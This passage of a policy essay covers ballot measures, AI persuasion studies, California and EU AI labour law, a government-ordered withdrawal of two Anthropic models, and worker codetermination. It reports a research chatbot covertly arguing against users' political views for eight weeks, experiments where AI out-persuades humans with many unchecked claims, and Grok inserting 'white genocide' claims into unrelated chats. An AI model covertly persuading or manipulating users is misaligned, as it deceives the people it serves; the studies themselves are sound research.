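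Landowners usually need permission to build, and American towns had the power to refuse it long before AI. A bank needs no such permission to install a voice bot, so opponents have to get a new law passed before they can block it. The town where the bank's customers live can't easily pass one, because the software may run in another state and serve the whole country. The United States doesn't hold referendums on federal law, and only about half of the states let citizens put a law on the ballot themselves.

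It is also harder to say what such a law should forbid. Inspectors can measure 25 megawatts, but they would struggle to decide whether a call-sorting bot like the Commonwealth Bank's replaces staff or helps them. A data centre also has neighbours, who can see the site and worry about noise, water and electricity bills. A bot may affect more people, but they are scattered and many don't know their employer plans to use it.

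Blocking enough data centres could still slow the use of AI. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. But voters could not choose which uses to slow. Scarcer computing power would raise costs for a hospital's diagnostic system as well as for a call-centre bot, and the companies that could pay most would probably get what was available.

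Voters have occasionally decided questions about software directly. In 2020, Californians approved Proposition 24, which created a privacy agency and instructed it to write rules on automated decisions. Another measure on the same ballot is a better guide to how a vote about workers and technology might go.

### Proposition 22

Uber and other platform companies use software to match drivers with customers, set prices and monitor work. In 2019, California passed a law that made it much harder to treat their drivers as independent contractors, who lack most of the rights of employees. In August 2020, a court ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. The companies used the threat of suspending their services in the state as leverage, much as workers do when they threaten to strike, until a higher court put the order on hold.

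The companies also wrote their own law and put it to the voters. Proposition 22 kept drivers as contractors and gave them some new benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time on a job but not for time waiting for one. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and their allies spent about $205 million supporting it, while the opponents, mainly unions, spent about $20 million. The companies could also message drivers and customers through their own apps. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote, and its backers spent about $20 for each vote in favour.

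We can't tell how many of those votes the money won. Many customers wanted cheap rides and meals, and some drivers wanted to remain contractors so that they could choose their hours. But the money did let the companies write the measure and put it on the ballot. Voters could accept or reject it, but they couldn't choose to combine flexible hours with fuller employment rights.

The result proved hard to change. The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths majority in each house. A judge struck the measure down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023 and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. However, the appeals court removed a restriction on legislation about collective bargaining, and in 2025, five years after the vote, the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers a way to unionise while remaining contractors.

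The industry won in 2020 and lost nearly everywhere in 2026, perhaps because the burdens fell on different people. Data centres burden the people voting on them, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Proposition 22 offered millions of customers a cheap service, largely at the expense of a much smaller number of drivers. A vote on whether companies may replace call-centre staff with AI would look more like Proposition 22, at least until automation threatened most voters' own jobs. Direct votes may therefore protect residents much better than they protect workers in any one occupation.

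The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI will make citizens' ballot measures cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft laws and help organisers find supporters. This would help campaigners with small budgets, but it would help companies too. Altman also worries that AI will be used to persuade voters with messages tailored to each of them.

### Whether AI could change what voters want

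AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

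AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were inaccurate. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

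When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign could avoid this loss by holding its conversations just before polling day. The effect of ordinary advertising also fades. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

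In all these experiments, however, people had agreed to talk with whoever was trying to persuade them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some voters' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

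Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by about 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Opportunities for hidden persuasion were rare. Although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic topics to the home page, 40% never had one in which basic income came up. If the whole effect fell on the other 60%, their support moved by less than 2 points, so mentioning basic income in passing also had far less effect than arguing for it directly.

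A one-point shift can still decide a close vote. If one voter in a hundred switched from no to yes, a measure heading for defeat by 50.5% to 49.5% would pass by the same margin. The researchers also expected views on basic income to be fairly easy to change, because politicians seldom discuss it. Views on AI regulation may be similarly easy to change, since most voters care less about it than about many other issues. AI companies have an obvious interest in the issue, but a company that tried to sway those views would risk being caught. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people quickly noticed.

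A government could pass the influence test while carrying out opinions that an AI company had planted. Being persuaded doesn't make an opinion any less a voter's own, since people have always changed their minds after hearing arguments. Persuasion becomes a problem if one side can make far more arguments than the other, or if voters don't know who is arguing with them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

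For now, the main protection is that people don't often discuss politics with chatbots, but campaigns can start those conversations themselves. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and one with as much money as the backers of Proposition 22 could contact every voter in a state. Voters would still have to keep replying. The policy conversations in Hackenburg's first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants had signed up for a study.

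## Tracing AI law into what companies do

Even if voters know what they want and politicians agree with them, a call-centre worker gains nothing until employers change how they use AI. A law could help by letting workers find out that an employer is using AI to manage or replace them, contest what the AI does, or stop its use. The best-known American AI laws give workers none of these powers because legislators wrote them to prevent disasters.

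### Laws against catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Mass unemployment would not count, because losing a job is neither an injury nor property damage.

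In the act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else. If a developer sells a model to a bank and the bank uses it to replace its clerks, only the developer has deployed the model, and the act gives the bank no duties.

The public won't learn much about incidents, because California's public records law does not apply to reports of them and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries. Only the attorney general can sue a developer, for up to $1 million per violation.

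Two similar laws take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws protect workers from disasters, as they protect everyone else, but they don't protect workers from their employers.

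### The "No Robo Bosses" bill

California's legislators have also tried to regulate AI at work directly. In December 2024, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, known as the "No Robo Bosses" bill. It dealt with automated decision systems, meaning software that assists or replaces a manager's judgement by scoring, classifying or recommending. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the provisions that let workers appeal and sue, according to CSDA (2025), an association of local public agencies. The version they passed, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), still required employers to warn workers 30 days before first using such a system and to keep a list of every system in use. It covered independent contractors as well as employees.

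Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He agreed that these systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover "even the most innocuous tools". He had a point, since the bill could have covered simple scheduling software, but workers can hardly contest a system they don't know exists.

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, let workers sue. The March draft also banned predicting workers' behaviour and limited the use of personal data to set individual pay, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The draft required human involvement whenever software helped an employer decide to discipline or dismiss someone. Legislators amended the bill eight times between March and August, according to LegiScan's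 *CA SB947* (2026), and changed or removed every one of these provisions.

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on software. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may use the same data as the software, so the check could miss an error in it. The employer doesn't have to mention the software until it announces the punishment, and the worker can then ask for a description of the data.

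The new law, SB 947, is stronger than SB 7 in two ways. An employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate, and in legal proceedings the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the software. But SB 947 doesn't require notice before the software is used, and it no longer expressly covers contractors, which probably leaves out most of the drivers affected by Proposition 22. It also only permits California's Labor Commissioner to enforce it ("may"), while SB 7 required enforcement ("shall").

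*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had told Newsom their support for his expected presidential campaign would depend on nine AI bills, and that he signed seven of them. This suggests that the unions had influence, but we can't tell how much they changed his mind and how much SB 947 was changed to suit him, because the advance notices he objected to had been removed from that bill.

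From January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy agency will require businesses to tell people before automated technology makes significant decisions about them, including employment decisions, and to let them opt out in some cases, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The rules apply only where technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, so an employer may avoid them by giving a manager a real part in the decision.

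### Laws on replacing workers

The March draft of a separate California bill, SB 951, required 90 days' notice before AI replaced workers and protected them from dismissal during that time, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the bill would have applied when AI eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer.

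The enacted law is much weaker than the draft. California already required 60 days' notice when an establishment with at least 75 workers laid off 50 or more within 30 days. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows that employers must now also state in the notice which jobs AI will replace, which tasks it will take over and what kind of system it is. They still don't need anyone's consent. The Commonwealth Bank's 45 redundancies would have required notice under the draft but not under the enacted law.

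A few other new Californian laws do limit the replacement of workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. This third law would help staff like those at the Commonwealth Bank, but a company could still cut most of its call centre staff if enough remained to answer the customers who asked for a human.

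In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, who called the laws a "breakthrough moment" but thought much more was needed. The most direct limits on replacing workers with AI apply to public education, where the state provides much of the funding and can set conditions. Private employers can still replace most of their staff if they give the required notice.

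### What European law adds

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions. The act also treats AI as "high-risk" if employers use it to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign a competent person to oversee it. People seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's part in it.

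Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards were not ready. The proposal was part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI that manages workers much more than AI that replaces them. Software that scores employees' calls, like that at Co-op Legal Services, would probably be high-risk under the Act because it monitors performance. A voice bot that took over the calls would not be, because it makes no decisions about individual workers. The company would mainly have to tell callers that they were talking to a machine.

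The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Platforms must tell them about automated monitoring and decisions, and a human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision broke the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It binds companies mainly through those laws, so workers whose governments are late have to wait for these protections.

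| Law | Can workers learn of the AI? | Can they contest it? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | They can read developers' safety plans, which don't cover employers' use | No | No |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Yes, once they face discipline or dismissal | They can request a description of their data and complain to the Labor Commissioner | Not themselves, but the commissioner can order temporary relief |
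| SB 951 | Yes, 60 days before a large layoff | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes, before use | They can request an explanation and complain to a regulator | Not themselves, but a regulator can restrict an unlawful system |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, by their first working day | Yes, through human review | They can have some decisions reversed but cannot block the system |

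### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

These laws took years, but in June 2026 the American government took two AI models out of use almost immediately. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order said expressly that it created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

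Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In late June, OpenAI also initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

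The Commerce Department's order bound Anthropic, a leading developer, within a day, and Anthropic could easily reverse the release because it ran the models on servers it controlled. But no legislature voted on the withdrawal, and the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the voluntary scheme was also secret.

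Defenders of the order can point out that Congress gave the executive its powers over exports and that voters elected the president. A government may also have to act on a security threat before it can explain the threat publicly. These are good reasons to allow emergency action, but not to keep the rules for it secret. The withdrawal may have matched public opinion, since most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but that doesn't show that public opinion influenced it. Voters who cannot see an order can hardly judge whether to reward or punish the government for it.

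The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export rules cover access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that Commerce imposed the compulsory approval that the executive order had ruled out. It also notes that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without published rules or reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order was retaliation, and other companies may decide it is safer not to offend the government. Pettit would call this domination, even if officials used their power wisely.

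By late September the administration was relying on promises again. Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*). Neither approach gave workers any power over their employers. Shutting down a model, like blocking data centres, affects useful and harmful uses alike.

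### Why a law may change little

Ordinary legislation moves much more slowly than AI deployment. SB 947 will take effect almost 31 months after SB 7 was introduced, while the Commonwealth Bank announced its redundancies a month after switching on its bot. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that regulation often arrives only after a system's design has had widespread effects that are hard to undo. Staff cuts are also hard to undo, and companies often make them before regulation arrives.

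Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Under SB 951, the employer decides whether AI caused a "substantial part" of a layoff, and can cite falling demand instead. Under SB 947, the employer first decides whether it relied "primarily" on software. The employer must prove this if a case reaches a court or the commissioner, but a worker who never receives a notice may not know there are grounds for a complaint.

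New York City's experience suggests this is a serious problem. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers could decide whether the law covered their software. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a December 2025 report by the state comptroller.

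Low penalties make the problem worse. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If the state caught one violation in ten, skipping the human check would cost an employer $50 on average, perhaps less than the check itself. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists getting the job back as another possible remedy. These could deter employers much more than the $500 penalty, but only if the commissioner or a prosecutor brings enough cases. For developers, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. The EU can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the high-risk rules.

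Federal laws may also override state AI laws, since the US Constitution gives a valid federal law priority over a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. He cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so they stand unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

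Supporters of pre-emption argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that one state should not set policy for the whole country. These are reasonable arguments for a national law with real protections. But Congress has not passed a general law on AI at work, so blocking the state laws now would leave most workers with no replacement.

National borders also limit voters' power over AI. Australian users of Fable 5 lost access because of a decision by a government that Australians cannot vote out. Parliaments have more power over local deployers than over foreign developers. Australia may not be able to control how an American company trains a model, but it can tell an Australian bank how to use one. The bank needs Australian customers and a licence, so it cannot easily leave, though it may be able to send some work abroad. To address this,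 the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. Regulators will still find it hard to inspect a company with no office or assets in Europe, and they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Expiry dates, inspectors and treaties

Legislators could counter slow procedure with sunset clauses, which end a law or a permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A parliament could allow a new kind of workplace monitoring for two years, after which employers would have to justify keeping it. Delay would then hurt the employers instead of the workers. This would protect jobs only if employers had to keep enough trained staff to reverse the change, and companies that had come to depend on a system would lobby hard for renewal. None of the worker protections described above uses a sunset clause this way. The one in SB 951 ends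 a requirement to study AI's effects on hiring.

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that people have no real way to refuse AI and gain rights only "after the harm occurs", as with SB 947's notices. They would let bodies such as tenants' councils and tribal governments approve or reject AI tools, and let individuals refuse some systems before suffering any harm. Their proposal covers public functions such as welfare and housing, and extending it to private employers would require new laws. It would also need limits so that no group had a permanent veto.

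Inspectors could make regulators less dependent on what companies say about themselves. Under the AI Act, authorities will be able to demand documents and, in some cases, a high-risk system's source code. California's Labor Commissioner can investigate complaints and order temporary relief while a case continues. Such relief could come close to passing the refusal test, because it might delay a dismissal until someone independent had reviewed it. A state could go further by letting inspectors visit without a complaint and examine how an employer's software had treated all its staff. These powers would have little effect unless governments paid for enough inspectors who understood the systems.

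International agreements could make it harder for companies to escape rules by moving, but so far governments have mostly issued declarations. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

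Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British workers may have to wait for other governments to agree before their own parliament acts.

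## Adding a say at the workplace

A legislature can give workers a say over their own workplace with one law. Workers can then use that right for every software system their employer later buys, often before the employer switches it on.

### From notice to board seats

Suppose an insurance company wants to use AI to score its staff's phone calls and, later, to answer some of the calls. If the staff have a right to be notified, the company must tell them what the software does and when it will start using it. They can complain or look for other jobs, but the company can still use the software.

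If the staff had a right to be consulted, as at the Commonwealth Bank, they might persuade the company to drop a misleading measure from the scores, but the company would still make the decision. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, proposes requiring British employers to disclose their use of AI and consult on it, or even negotiate over it.

Bargaining can produce a binding contract, for example one that forbids the company from dismissing anyone because of a score. The company doesn't have to agree to this, so what a union gets depends largely on how much a strike or bad publicity would hurt the company. Once both sides have signed, the union can enforce the contract even if the company changes its mind.

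If the company needs consent, it cannot start until the staff's representatives agree or a neutral body overrules them, so delay hurts the company more than the staff.

Seats on the board give elected workers a vote on large investments and on who runs the company. Worker directors might also hear about an AI system before the company buys it. But they are nearly always in a minority, so the shareholders' directors can outvote them. Staff who want to stop or change a particular system would usually do better with a right of consent.

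### What a German works council can block

Employees in any German workplace with at least five workers can elect a works council, which is legally separate from the unions. Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. They have applied it to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company's Facebook page. Most AI that employees use at work records who did what, so the rule probably covers most of it.

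If the employer and the works council cannot agree, an arbitration board decides, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. Brenscheidt's guide for employers, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), therefore slightly overstates the council's right by calling it "a veto right, not a consultation right". The board has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The employer has to wait until the board rules, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that doesn't. The council cannot keep the software out forever, but it can delay it until someone independent has heard the objections, which is what the refusal test requires. Lawyers therefore advise companies to work out early whether they must involve the council (Covington, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects*, 2026).

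If Co-op Legal Services had been in Germany and its staff had elected a works council, it would have needed the council's consent to score their calls. The council could have demanded, for instance, that managers see only team averages. It would have much less power over a voice bot like the Commonwealth Bank's, because this right covers systems that monitor employees, and the more completely a system replaces employees, the fewer it monitors.

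German councils have weaker rights over job losses. An employer must tell the council about planned AI early enough for the council's views to affect the plan. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must also negotiate over major changes that could harm staff. The council cannot force the employer to keep the jobs, but the arbitration board can impose a "social plan", which usually provides severance pay and sometimes retraining. A cut of 45 jobs at a large bank might be too small to trigger this right, but a fundamental change in working methods can also do so.

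The employer must consult the council before every dismissal, and the council can object on certain grounds, for example that the worker could do another job after retraining. The employer can go ahead with the dismissal anyway, but if the council has objected properly, a worker who sues can usually stay at work until the case ends.

The law has gaps. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see how employees used those accounts.

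Many employers also involve councils late or hardly at all. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 440 German companies with works councils in 2025 and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Of these councils, 53% took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it, when management makes the main design choices. About half reported a lack of involvement and had to fight even for rights the law guarantees. In 28% of cases, the council and management disagreed about what counted as AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that money may be one reason, since a council can hire an expert on AI at the company's expense.

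Agreements specifically about AI are still uncommon but spreading fast. Four companies reported having one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an agreement rose from two to 12.

### Technology agreements in Norway and the United States

Unions began negotiating over computers half a century ago. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to help its members understand the systems their employers were introducing. Union branches studied their own factories and drew up demands. In 1975, Norway's main union and employers' federations signed a general agreement on computer systems. It required employers to tell staff about planned systems early, in language non-specialists could understand, and allowed staff to elect "data shop stewards" to follow the plans.

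Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, to this work. Unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Workers resisted the technology less when they had some influence over it. Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive the method for AI, but they accept that no workplace could take part in training the largest models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. Staff could still help adapt those models to their own work.

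The Scandinavian agreements mainly gave workers information and a role in planning, and they couldn't preserve demand for a trade. In the early 1980s, Nordic printing workers helped design page-layout tools that would use their skills. Desktop publishing later let other people do much of that work.

Some recent American contracts contain firmer limits. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a rule that studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell writers if any material they are given was generated by AI. That year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by launching AI products without the required notice and human oversight.

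Video game performers went on strike over AI for almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025. Their new contract requires a company to get a performer's consent before creating a digital replica of them. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so the company cannot replace them with their replicas. Few other workers have obtained similar protections.

Screenwriters and performers are relatively hard to replace, and they have strong unions, which most American workers lack. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that even a unionized employer that closes part of its business for economic reasons has to bargain only over the effects on staff, not over the decision itself. It is often unclear whether the same applies to replacing staff with AI, so the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers'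 right to bargain over such replacements.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

A company that accepts limits on AI may lose business to rivals that don't. Sectoral bargaining is meant to prevent this. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines it as one or more unions negotiating with several employers, with the resulting standards applying across an industry or region.

American think tanks on the left took up this idea in late 2026 as a response to AI. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that high union membership in an industry is sometimes not enough to protect jobs. In November, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, by Patrick Oakford, proposed that Congress let states organise bargaining over AI between unions and groups of employers. Federal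 labour law currently pre-empts most state laws on private-sector bargaining. Also in November, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* put more emphasis on the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union.

In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supports broader bargaining but opposes loosening pre-emption because it also prevents states from weakening unions. Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do, and more people live in those states. Oakford's exception should reduce this danger because it covers only AI and related technologies, but a state hostile to unions would have little reason to use it well.

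States can already act for workers whom federal labour law doesn't cover. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that Massachusetts, Illinois and California have given ride-hailing drivers a way to bargain across their industry, and that some 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts won a union in spring 2026. Rhinehart thinks these laws will test whether people join a union when they would get the benefits anyway. Software that sets each worker's pay separately could also hinder organising. *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (Levine, 2026) argues that people find it harder to organise when each of them can see only their own terms.

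Industry standards boards bring together representatives of workers, employers and government to recommend or set rules for an industry. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes boards that would set binding minimum pay and oversee the use of technology. Such a board could, for example, require every call centre in a state to consult its staff before using a voice bot, even if its staff had no union.

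Employers can object that a single standard suits some firms badly and that large companies can absorb its costs more easily than small ones. A board gets its authority from the government, so it may achieve little when the government sides with employers. Rhinehart thinks such boards can improve conditions but cannot replace unions.

### What worker representation has changed

The best evidence on board seats comes from a change in German law. Before August 1994, workers elected a third of the supervisory board in nearly all German stock corporations. Parliament then abolished this requirement for new corporations with 500 or fewer employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the board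 seats probably caused any lasting difference.

The researchers found hardly any difference in pay. After adjusting for differences between workers, they estimated that companies with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, depending on the method, and they could rule out an effect above 4%. Workers did not receive a larger share of their companies' income either. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, although critics had predicted that investors would hold back for fear that workers would take the returns.

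Other countries' experience is similar. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews studies of worker representation across Europe. In Finland, giving workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to board representation reduced involuntary job losses by about 2 percentage points and had little effect on pay. The review also examines ten national reforms and finds no clear effect on wage growth, productivity or the labour share, though these estimates are imprecise.

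*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) offers three explanations for such small effects. The laws give workers little formal power, many European employers already listen to staff informally, and unions and strict labour laws already deal with many of the same problems. Good evidence supports the first. Fewer than 5% of Finnish worker directors thought they could affect company strategy, and worker representatives in several countries complained that they heard about decisions only after management had made them. Managers also often overrode representatives' objections to layoffs.

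The other two explanations suggest that board seats might achieve more in the United States, where workers have fewer protections. But a study of large French firms, where relations between managers and workers are much more hostile than in Germany or Finland, found similarly small effects. A minority of board seats would probably not achieve much in the United States either.

Works councils have more direct power over job losses, and the evidence on automation is more encouraging. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German workplaces that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They compared each worker with a similar one in the same industry and occupation, separately for workplaces with and without a council. When robots arrived, production workers in workplaces with councils became about 4 percentage points more likely to keep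 their jobs.

This effect appeared only where replacement workers were easy to find. Where they were scarce, employers kept about as many workers with or without a council. The councils therefore helped most where workers had the least bargaining power, which suggests that legal rights can make up for some of the leverage workers lose. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those doing routine manual tasks by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing pay cuts. The share of employees in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in workplaces with councils, and this gap widened to about 15 points when the robots arrived.

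Councils did not make employers buy fewer robots, and employers with councils bought better ones. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) similarly found that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technology. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that the representatives were the reason.

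Robots may be a poor guide to AI, however, because they usually took over particular manual tasks and employers still needed many of the same people for other work. Employees also decide whether to elect a council, and councils are much more common in large workplaces, so some of the difference may have other causes. Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, which describes an ongoing study of German councils, calls the effect of worker representation on new technology "largely unstudied".

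### When a strike stops hurting

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a day and pays $150,000 of it in wages. If AI can produce a share c of the firm's normal output without the staff, a strike costs the firm

(1 − c) × $1,000,000 − $150,000

a day, because it loses the rest of its output but doesn't have to pay the strikers.

| Share of output AI can cover | Income lost per day | Wages saved per day | Net cost of the strike per day |
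|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 85% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

If AI can cover more than 85% of the firm's output, the firm makes more money during the strike than before it. This threshold depends on how much of the firm's income goes on wages. If wages took 60%, a strike would stop reducing profit once AI could cover 40% of output. Businesses that spend heavily on staff, such as call centres, could reach their threshold early.

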